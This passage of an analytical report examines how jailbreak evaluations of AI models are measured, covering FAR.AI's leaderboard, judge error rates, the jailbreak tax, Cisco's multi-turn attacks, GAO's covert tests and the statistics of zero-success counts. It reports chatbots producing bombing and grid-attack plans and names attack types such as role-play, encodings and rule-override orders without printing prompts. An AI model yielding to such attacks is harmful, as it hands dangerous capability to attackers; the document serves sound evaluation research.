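The second term adds less than a percentage point here, so we can leave it out. A technique that truly works on 75% of requests, which is FAR.AI's bar for a universal jailbreak, would have a measured success rate of 0.764 × 0.75, or about 57%. The next table shows how such a technique does in the first and last stages of FAR.AI's funnel.

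| True success rate | Judge | Measured rate | Chance of passing the first screen (4 of 8) | Chance of reaching 54 of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Perfect | 75% | 97% | 56% |
| 75% | Catches 76.4% | 57% | 78% | Under 1% |
| 100% | Catches 76.4% | 76% | 98% | 67% |

The 75% threshold is much stricter in practice than it sounds. A technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to be measured at 75%, and even one that never failed would miss the threshold a third of the time. A technique that deserves to count as universal would usually pass the first screen but almost certainly fail the last.

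These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent across requests and equally common for every model, technique and domain. The second assumption is wrong, because the judge missed 33.3% of real jailbreaks in biology and only 11.4% in cyber. At the biology rate, a technique that worked on every request would be judged successful on at least 54 of 72 requests only about 8% of the time, while at the cyber rate it would almost always reach that number. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models it ranked. The judge may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because the same judge identified ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3 when an expert assembled the attacks.

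The judge's error rate probably varies by technique too. FAR.AI counted hundreds of universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the judge missed a quarter of every technique's successes, nearly all of those techniques would have to work almost every time to be counted. It seems more likely that the judge grades answers accurately for some techniques and badly for others, perhaps because the format of those answers is strange. In that case, the count is roughly right for the first group but omits much of the second.

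Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks. They argue that the ranking still holds because the miss rates for the two models they could check were close, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. They add that any universal jailbreak in domains this dangerous is a reason to improve the safeguards.

This is a good defence of the ranking, because the judge would have to be extremely inconsistent to turn hundreds of universal jailbreaks into none. It is a weaker defence of the zeros themselves, because the models with comparable miss rates are the ones that failed. The number of variants that survived the first screen is a better guide to whether a robust model has no universal jailbreaks or a few, because missing a quarter of successful responses affects that number much less.

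### MLCommons' judge errs the other way

MLCommons also uses language models as judges, but they score each answer from 0 to 2 on *legitimization* (whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable) and from 0 to 2 on *enablement* (whether it helps somebody do it). For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that enthusiastically endorses violence but contains no instructions is therefore a violation for MLCommons, though it would not count as a jailbreak under FAR.AI's test. The difference makes sense given what each organisation tests, because hate speech is harmful in itself, while an answer about nerve agents that contains no useful information does not help a terrorist.

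Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 859 answers. It missed 16.4% of the violations and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable answers as violations. They had tuned it to miss as few violations as possible, which usually causes more false alarms. The human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the verdict (0.88), but less well on legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). One person then labelled each of the remaining answers.

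The judge's 37.9% false-positive rate can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged that share of acceptable answers, even perfectly safe systems would have a measured violation rate of 37.9%, and any real violations would push it higher. The measured rates were 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without. The judge must have flagged a far smaller share of acceptable answers on the benchmark than among the validation answers, which came from only 15 harmful requests. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the published violation rates.

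Maple and colleagues tell readers not to treat the rates as precise. Grading against a reference system cancels some of the errors all systems share, but they acknowledge that it can't cancel errors that vary between systems or attacks.

A zero from a judge like this would be impressive, because its mistakes are mostly false alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a flawless system would have only about a 7% chance of getting through the 264 plain requests without a flag. FAR.AI's judge mostly makes the opposite mistake, missing successful jailbreaks, which makes a zero easier to get.

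### Is a counted success any use to an attacker?

None of these judges establishes that the harmful information is correct. An attack that buries a request in code or an elaborate story might confuse the model enough to spoil its answer. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the *jailbreak tax*. Measuring it on real weapons questions is difficult, so they used questions with known answers and made models refuse them. In some tests they instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology. In others they reworded school arithmetic to be about bombs or drug smuggling, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers:

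jailbreak tax = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without restrictions

The researchers counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a refusal didn't count as a wrong answer. In one example, the correct answer was a 20-kilogram difference between two smugglers' loads. The jailbroken model showed detailed working but answered 7.

Across eight attacks, the tax, or loss of accuracy, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The attacks with the largest losses used a second language model to rephrase the request repeatedly. How often an attack got an answer had little relation to how good the answers were. Two of the rephrasing attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but the loss of accuracy on that test reached 26%. Larger models did not lose less accuracy, at least among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

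*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that, among newer models, the strongest lose little accuracy when jailbroken, which suggests that a success rate does not greatly overstate the danger from them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using five sets of biology questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think. Much of the difference arose because 19 of the jailbreaks used codes, and the stronger models could decode messages that Haiku could not.

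The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues took most of their jailbreaks from experienced red-teamers and bug bounty hunters who had attacked real safeguards, while the attacks in the 2025 work came mainly from academic papers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Their strongest model was far more capable than any Llama 3.1 model. The 2025 finding that size didn't help may mean that none of the models in that work was capable enough to follow the attacks' instructions and still answer the question.

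A jailbreak can also get past filters without greatly reducing the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues ran an automated adaptive attack on the three Claude models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers. The attack got 92–100% of harmful biology prompts past the classifier, and the model lost less than 5% of its accuracy. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less accurate when arguing that it is safe to release.

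Their evidence covers only one company's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The tax was also larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average. Timm and colleagues cite this work to explain why they don't test accuracy, but they slightly overstate the finding when they write that the tax disappears as models improve. The tax is probably small for a single technical question put to a strong model, which is what FAR.AI tests, but it may still be large for a long project carried out by an agent.

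## What have outside tests of deployed models found?

FAR.AI ran its 1,500 variants against the flagship models of four companies. In its July 2026 results, it reported hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of them and none for the other two. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, though it also works with developers to test their models.

| Model | Random search (1,000 variants) | Expert guidance (500 variants) | Average cost of finding one by random search |
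|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

Each variant counts once, even if it works in several domains. The 95% confidence intervals are about 50 to 80 for Grok and about 11 to 28 for Gemini, so the difference between them is too large to be due to chance in the random draw.

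On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, against 6.3% of the random ones, a twelvefold difference. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 46% and 1.8%, a 26-fold difference. Timm and colleagues describe the expert as finding roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random search, which understates the expert's advantage because the expert had half as many variants to work with. An attacker with the expert's experience would probably succeed on Grok with the first or second variant they tried.

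The expert succeeded more often than the random search, but mostly on the same models and domains. Timm and colleagues compared success rates for the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, and the ranking was nearly the same for both search methods (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order). A developer can therefore find where its safeguards are weak without hiring an expert. The expert's jailbreaks did tend to work in more domains, while most of the random ones worked in only one.

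### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated its figures of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini by dividing what it spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 on random search against Grok and $5,000 against Gemini. The cost per jailbreak was higher for Gemini mostly because FAR.AI found fewer jailbreaks, but also because Gemini was more expensive to test. A company could raise this figure by charging more for its API, without making its model any safer.

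The figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures are a guide to relative difficulty, not a price. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have no average, only a statistical estimate that a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200 to find this way.

Timm and colleagues also made a more elaborate estimate for individual domains. They imagined an attacker who tries variants one at a time, screens each on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. They discounted near-duplicates, so that ten versions of one idea don't count as ten separate weaknesses.

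| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For both models, cyber is the most expensive of the four broken domains to break. Yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. The two figures seem to come from different calculations. A simple average treats all jailbreaks alike, so a domain with many similar jailbreaks looks very cheap to break, which may have happened with Grok in cyber. The dollar figures are therefore unreliable for identifying the weakest domain. They are more useful for comparing models, because the order of the models never changed when Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their estimate.

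Developers have probably worked hardest on biology, where random search found no jailbreaks on any of the four models. All four companies' filters blocked most of the biology requests even without a jailbreak. The expert found biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the expert found a similar or greater number for the newer model, so SpaceXAI appears to have fixed biology without addressing the other domains.

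Grok 4.5 also gave 15 of the 17 harmful answers to requests that used no jailbreak. Seven of the 15 concerned radiological and nuclear threats.

Two weeks before the July results, FAR.AI tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks for them either. Timm and colleagues attribute these results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. If that is right, SpaceXAI and Google could reach the same result with layered defences, but not quickly.

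FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as developers released new models. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have published results for any more models, though OpenAI and Google had both released new generations by then. The models for which it reported zero successful jailbreaks are no longer their developers' latest.

### Eleven on one test, zero on another

0DIN also tested Claude Fable 5. Hall reports that 11 jailbreaks in 0DIN's stored catalogue succeeded against it, compared with 91 against Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7.

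0DIN sells a scanner that checks models against known attacks, and Hall's post advertises it. So the company has a reason to show that even the best model still has vulnerabilities.

A month later FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This may be because Anthropic had blocked 0DIN's eleven by then. 0DIN ran its test before Anthropic suspended the model on June 12, and FAR.AI ran its own in the week of July 13. The two testers' results differ even more for Opus 4.8. 0DIN had 91 working jailbreaks for it by the middle of June, and FAR.AI found no universal ones in the week of June 29. Anthropic may have blocked some of the 91 in between, but it would be surprising if it had blocked them all.

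The rule for what counts as a success probably matters more. FAR.AI's 75% threshold excludes a variant that works on half the requests in a domain. Hall doesn't state how a jailbreak qualified as one of the eleven. If it only had to work on a few requests, a model could have dozens of jailbreaks under 0DIN's rule and none under FAR.AI's.

The two organisations may also have tested different kinds of requests. FAR.AI tested requests about hacking and mass-casualty weapons, and Timm and colleagues chose these areas partly because developers have put the most effort into protecting them. Hall doesn't say which harms 0DIN's count covers. It could include jailbreaks that get Claude to write something illegal but much less dangerous, which FAR.AI would not have looked for.

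Finally, the attacks were different. Somebody may have spent days refining one of 0DIN's jailbreaks against Claude, whereas FAR.AI didn't aim its variants at any particular model. An attack in 0DIN's catalogue could easily have no close equivalent among FAR.AI's variants.

So both numbers can be correct. Eleven is more useful for judging whether known jailbreaks still worked on Fable 5 at its release. FAR.AI's zero is more relevant to whether a single method could dependably get weapons advice, though it covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried.

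0DIN's test can show improvement that FAR.AI's can't. FAR.AI found nothing on either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, and a count that is already zero can't show whether Anthropic's safeguards improved between the two. 0DIN's count fell from 91 to 11, which suggests a large improvement, but Hall gives no total for the catalogue, so readers can't convert the counts into rates. Hall also warns that the suspension cut short the testing that produced the 11. If 0DIN had longer to test the two Opus models, the difference in testing time explains some of the fall.

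### Attackers who keep talking

FAR.AI's attacks follow a script. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) let the attacker change tactics during a conversation, and attacks succeeded against every model they tested. Both work at Cisco, which sells software for protecting AI applications and so benefits when customers think the models' built-in safeguards are inadequate.

They tested 15 proprietary models in two ways. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts, and then an average of about 466 attacks in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. Success rates for the conversational attacks ran from 7.89% to 88.30%, and for single prompts from 2.19% to 64.91%. These are some of the results:

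| Model | Single prompts | Conversational attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost identical attack success rates on single prompts, but once the attacker could respond, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. A buyer who saw only the first column would not have known this. The two Grok rows show the same model with reasoning on and off, and turning it on halved the attack success rate in conversation. A success rate quoted for "Grok 4.1 Fast" without the reasoning setting could be off by 45 percentage points.

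Amazon's model did much better in conversation than on single prompts, as did two others in the Nova family. Giving an attacker more chances is unlikely to make a model safer, so the explanation is probably that the two tests used different kinds of requests. Among the single prompts, requests for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice succeeded most often, and a model may refuse requests about murder more reliably than requests for profanity. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't cleanly measure the effect of conversation. The change in the models' ranking is still good evidence that a single-prompt score can't replace a conversational one.

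Conley and Chang also chose prompts likely to succeed and tested the models without the filters and instructions of a finished product, so their rates are probably higher than an attacker would see against a well-defended product. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, so the error rate of the judging is unknown. Their models are also older than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard. These results do not contradict FAR.AI's zeros, but those zeros give little reason to expect another zero when the attacker can improvise.

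Covert tests by GAO, which has no commercial interest in the results, support the same conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four chatbots helped to plan an attack, each in under 12 hours. Two produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid, including targets, timing and methods. GAO labeled the chatbots A to D and did not disclose which one produced which plan.

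GAO's testers had hours to get one usable plan from each chatbot, and they didn't need a method that would work on three quarters of all questions about explosives. Claude and ChatGPT could therefore fail GAO's test in the spring while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored zero on FAR.AI's in the summer, even if nobody had changed the safeguards.

Gray Swan has published some of the newest outside results. It sells AI security products and testing, and takes its benchmark attacks from its public contests. For models released in November 2026, the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards was:

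| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three models did worse on biology than on chemistry, whereas in FAR.AI's random search, biology was the only domain where every model withstood the attacks. The tests used different models and different attacks, and people paid to get past the biology filters may have found attacks that FAR.AI's combinations don't include. It would be unwise to conclude from FAR.AI's results that biology is the safest area.

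In Gray Swan's November contest, which tested 24 models, attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). If attempts were independent, a contestant would have an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra after about 230 of them, which would take a persistent person a few days.

### Open-weight models and a wider range of harms

MLCommons tested eight open-weight models on 11 kinds of harm, most of them unrelated to weapons. Maple and colleagues report that 11.08% of answers were unsafe when the testers asked plainly and 18.65% under jailbreak attack. MLCommons sells no filter or scanner, but staff from Google DeepMind and other companies helped write the benchmark, and two of the eight models are Google's.

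Hardly any of the models had an increase near the average of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller ones got worse by about 21 points on average, which means the five larger ones barely changed as a group.

The three larger models that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. FAR.AI broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May with an unaltered public jailbreak, so its result can't mean that it resists jailbreaks in general. The published results cover eleven attacks, and a model that does well against all eleven can still be easy to break with another.

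The attacks did most damage where the models had been most careful.

| Harm | Unsafe when asked plainly | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Maple and colleagues explain this by noting that a jailbreak can only remove refusals that exist. Models refuse nearly all plain requests about violent crime, so there are many refusals to remove. Under attack, the rates for all 11 harms were between about 15% and 23%. A harm's low rate on plain requests therefore did not predict its rate under a jailbreak.

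MLCommons based its plain-request figures on only 192 answers per harm, from 24 requests to each of eight models. The 1.56% rate for violent crimes therefore represents three unsafe answers, and one or two mistakes by the judge would change it a great deal. Such mistakes would hardly affect the conclusion, since the rate under attack was ten times as high.

The average also depends on which attacks MLCommons included. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording were only 12.0% to 14.9%. With more role-play and fewer encodings, the average rate of unsafe answers for the same eight models would have been well above 18.65%. Real attackers drop techniques that fail and repeat those that work, so their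 success rates would be closer to the higher figures.

### Three scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and three companies published test results for it that year. Holistic AI, which sells software for AI governance, tried 37 jailbreaks and reported that the model resisted all of them. Lakera, which sells a filter for AI applications, gave the model a risk score of 31.54 out of 100. In Gray Swan's arena, attackers succeeded in 1.45% to 1.61% of chats.

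Lakera's figure is a risk score, which can't be converted into an attack success rate without knowing how Lakera weighted its tests. The three results therefore can't be compared as failure rates. Read that way, they would imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never failed, failed a third of the time, or failed about once in 65 chats, and that Lakera's rate was roughly twenty times Gray Swan's.

Holistic AI's perfect score is compatible with Gray Swan's 1.5%. If each of Holistic AI's 37 jailbreaks had the same 1.5% chance of working as a chat in Gray Swan's arena, the chance that all of them would fail would be 0.985^37, or about 57%. The chance of a perfect score was probably higher than that, because contestants competing for money probably attack better than a fixed list of prompts does.

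The three companies would have had to use the same unit of measurement, attacks, harms and judge for their scores to be comparable. A chat can contain many messages, so a rate per chat differs from a rate per prompt. A newer test from Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations into one safety score, which rises when a model refuses more harmful requests and also when it answers more harmless ones. Two models with the same score could therefore differ considerably in how easily they can be jailbroken.

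Developers' rankings vary less from test to test than their scores do. Cisco's conversational attacks worked most often on models from xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Google, and all the jailbreaks FAR.AI found in July were on newer models from the same two developers. Claude and GPT models did better than both developers' models in each test, and in Gray Swan's November results OpenAI's new models again did better than Google's. These testers used different attacks and judged the answers differently, so a shared mistake is unlikely to explain the agreement. The evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger safeguards than Google and SpaceXAI in mid-2026 is therefore good, and much better than the evidence for any particular failure rate.

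## What does a count of zero successes show statistically?

If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, a tester who makes a hundred attempts will probably see no successes. The measured attack success rate is then 0%, although the true rate is 0.1%. Doctors have the same problem when they judge a treatment that hasn't yet harmed anybody. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons who claimed zero deaths that a complication can be absent from a series of operations and still happen later.

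*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983). An old contrast agent, which makes organs show up on a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Radiologists try a new agent on 167 patients and nobody reacts. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance (0.9985^167) of seeing no reactions, so the result is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

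### The upper bound and the rule of three

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, this is tiny, so a zero result makes large values of p implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The *upper confidence bound* is the value of p at which a zero result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

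(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is approximately −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For the 167 patients, it gives 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent.

The shortcut's figure is too high for very small samples. With ten attempts, it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 25.9%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* advises using the shortcut only with at least 30 observations.

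| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

The first row uses the size of Holistic AI's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the second uses the size of a later test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the third uses the size of FAR.AI's random search.

Zero successes in 37 attacks is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks. If FAR.AI had drawn only 37 random variants, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had a 51% chance of resisting all of them, and even Grok 4.5 would have had a 9% chance.

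A 95% bound means that a tester who calculates bounds this way for many systems will set them too low at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. A tester who wants to be wrong at most one time in 100 can use 4.6/n instead.

The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives a bound of 1.5%. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Running more attempts in the coding environment would not have predicted this higher rate.

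### When 720 runs amount to 72

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. The Claude Code test had 72 scenarios, and the testers ran each one ten times. If the model always behaves the same way in the same scenario, the nine repeats add no information. The effective sample size is then 72, and the bound rises from 0.42% to 4.1%.

The truth is usually somewhere in between. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how far they agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

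effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the 720 runs are worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%.

A tester can't estimate ρ from a zero result, because when every run fails, the repeats agree perfectly whether or not they are independent. The tester has to look at similar tests in which some attacks worked. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports three such tests, all for prompt injection, with extended thinking on and extra safeguards off.

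| Setting | Scenarios × attempts | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.54% (about 15) | 1 of 14 |
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.56% (about 45) | 13 of 40 |
| Browser | 129 × 10 | 3.70% (about 48) | 11 of 129 |

Attempts at the same scenario clearly tend to have the same outcome. All 15 or so successes in computer use came from one scenario. In coding, the 45 successes came from 13 scenarios, whereas successes scattered at random would have hit about 27. In the browser test, the attacker broke 11 scenarios, and on average more than 40% of the attempts at each of them succeeded.

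Anthropic then turned on its strongest browser safeguards, and all 1,290 attempts failed. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate. Counting scenarios instead gives 2.3%, which is the safer figure for scenarios outside the test. It means that an attack would succeed within ten attempts in at most 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Repeats are still worth running because they find weaknesses that show up only occasionally. In the one computer-use scenario that failed, the attack worked about 7.5% of the time, so a tester who tried it once would probably have recorded zero successes across all 14 scenarios. New scenarios find weaknesses in situations that haven't been tested. A tester with a budget for 720 runs can add repeats only by testing fewer scenarios, and should report both the number of scenarios and the number of repeats.

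### What a bound of 0.30% leaves open

In its random search, FAR.AI tested each of 1,000 variants with eight requests in each of five domains, so it sent at least 40,000 prompts to each model. The right sample size is still 1,000, because FAR.AI counted variants. Many variants share components, but this doesn't undermine the bound as repeated scenarios do, because FAR.AI drew the variants at random and they therefore represent the untested ones, including near-duplicates.

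If a random search tries 1,000 variants and none succeeds, the upper bound on the share of variants that work is 0.30%. In a space of 100 million variants, the search therefore can't rule out as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks, though the true number may well be zero.

The figure of 300,000 is rough because it assumes that every variant had the same chance of selection. FAR.AI gave each of its 23 core strategies an equal share of the sample, so if a strategy fit with fewer add-ons than others, each of its variants was more likely to be selected. The 0.30% therefore applies to variants drawn in FAR.AI's way, and the corresponding share of all possible variants could be higher or lower.

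It also applies only to variants that FAR.AI's judge would recognise. If the judge's misses are independent, a variant that actually works on 75% of requests has less than a 1% chance of passing the final stage. If 300 of the 1,000 variants were like this, FAR.AI would expect to confirm fewer than three, so a final count of zero wouldn't be very surprising. Most of the 300 would still have shown up among the variants that passed Stage 1.

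The 500 variants that FAR.AI's red-teamer chose don't support a bound of this kind. A bound on the whole space requires variants drawn at random, but the red-teamer picked ones that seemed likely to succeed, and nobody can say what larger group they represent. Even if that group is defined as "variants that this person would write", one person's 500 ideas can hardly be treated as independent draws from it. The formula gives 0.60% for these 500 variants and 0.20% for all 1,500 pooled, but neither figure is a valid bound.

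The expert's zero may nevertheless be the more impressive of the two. The same 500 variants included 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so if Claude Fable 5 had shared Gemini's weaknesses, they would have shown up. The success rate for random variants on the stronger models may also be far below 0.30%, since the expert did 12 to 26 times better than chance on the two weaker models. But that inference assumes that the expert's sense of what works carries over to models that none of the variants broke, which can't be checked with this test.

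### Where the $14,200 comes from

FAR.AI used its counts of zero successes to estimate how much a jailbreak would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that, if a universal jailbreak exists for either of the two strongest models, an attacker "would likely need to spend more than $14,000" to find it using FAR.AI's method. In the technical report, Timm and colleagues make a stronger claim, stating with 95% confidence that an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200.

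Their formula multiplies four things together:

average cost = price per prompt × prompts per variant × variants tried per success × correction for near-duplicates

Variants that pass the eight-request screen get a full test of 103 requests. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because it is the smallest sample that can distinguish a variant that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting a bad variant and a 20% risk of rejecting a good one. The correction raises the cost when the successful variants share most of their components.

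The third term is the number of variants divided by the number expected to succeed. When none has succeeded, this means dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three, which treats zero successes as compatible with an expected number of up to three. For 1,000 variants, the attacker would then need at least 334 tries per success on average.

This is a bound on the average cost of a search, and individual attackers can spend much less. If the true success rate is at its upper bound of 0.30%, a search costs $14,200 on average, at about $43 per variant.

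| Variants tried | Cost | Chance of having found a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | $720 | 5% |
| 100 | $4,300 | 26% |
| 231 | $9,800 | 50% |
| 334 | $14,200 | 63% |

An attacker who gives up after 100 variants has a one-in-four chance of success for less than a third of the advertised price. Nearly two thirds of attackers would pay less than the average, because a few very unlucky ones raise it. So the stronger wording is wrong. If the rate were 0.30%, 95% of attackers would have to spend more than about $720. The blog post's "likely" is more defensible, but it holds only if the true rate is below about 0.21%, and the data can't establish that with 95% confidence.

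A second problem is that the same $14,200 bound appears for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The formula's first term is the price per prompt, which differs between these models, so the bounds should differ too.

By a simpler calculation, a tester who spends S and finds nothing can be 95% confident that the average cost of a success is at least S/3. A bound of $14,200 therefore requires spending about $42,600 without a success. FAR.AI's random search against Grok cost about $3,700 across five domains, or about $740 for biology, which supports a bound of roughly $250.

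The published sensitivity tests support this too. An attacker who skips the screening must run all 103 requests on every variant, so by the formula the bound for an unbroken model should be about 13 times higher without screening, but it is $14,200 either way. Gemini's typical cost does rise as expected, from $393 with screening to $3,300 without.

The figure would fit an attacker who sends all 103 requests for each variant at about 41 cents a request. Perhaps FAR.AI calculated one ceiling for an expensive model and applied it to every model. At 41 cents, the bound for an attacker who did screen would be only about $1,100. A correction for near-duplicates could explain some of the difference, but FAR.AI calculates it from the successful variants, and there are none here.

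The ranking still holds, because FAR.AI broke two models hundreds of times and never broke the other two. But this does affect the headline claim of a more than hundredfold difference in security, which comes from comparing $14,200 with Grok's $58. If $1,100 replaced $14,200, the test would support a gap of at least nineteenfold. The real gap could be far larger, but FAR.AI would have to spend more on testing to show it.

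### What the tester believed beforehand

Bayesian statistics, unlike confidence bounds, can account for what the tester knew before the test. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and updates it with the data. The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*, which works as if the tester had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. After *n* more failures and no successes, *b* becomes *b* + *n*, and the best estimate of the rate is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

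Two priors are popular among people who want to assume as little as possible. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) puts more weight on the two extremes. After 1,000 failed variants they give:

| Prior | Best estimate of the rate | 95% probability that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys | 0.05% | 0.19% |

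The uniform prior agrees with the rule of three, giving an upper limit of 0.30%. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below that limit, which a confidence bound does not allow. But the two priors' best estimates differ by a factor of two, though both priors are meant to express ignorance. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when the count is zero. Both priors used here place half their weight on rates above 50%, an assumption nobody would make about a serious drug reaction.

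They recommend basing the prior on what people already know. For the new contrast agent, they use a prior whose average equals the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three. The sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the prior. Such a prior is reasonable when there is a long record of similar drugs. For jailbreaks, the record consists mostly of models that somebody eventually broke, and if a developer assumed a very low rate at the start, the result would mainly reflect that assumption.

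Winkler and colleagues also warn against choosing an upper bound for further calculations just because it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that the baby had the disorder came out below 2%. With their best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure made the danger look smaller. A company that wants to know how much harm to expect from jailbreaks should likewise use the best estimate, and use the upper bound only to judge how bad things could be.

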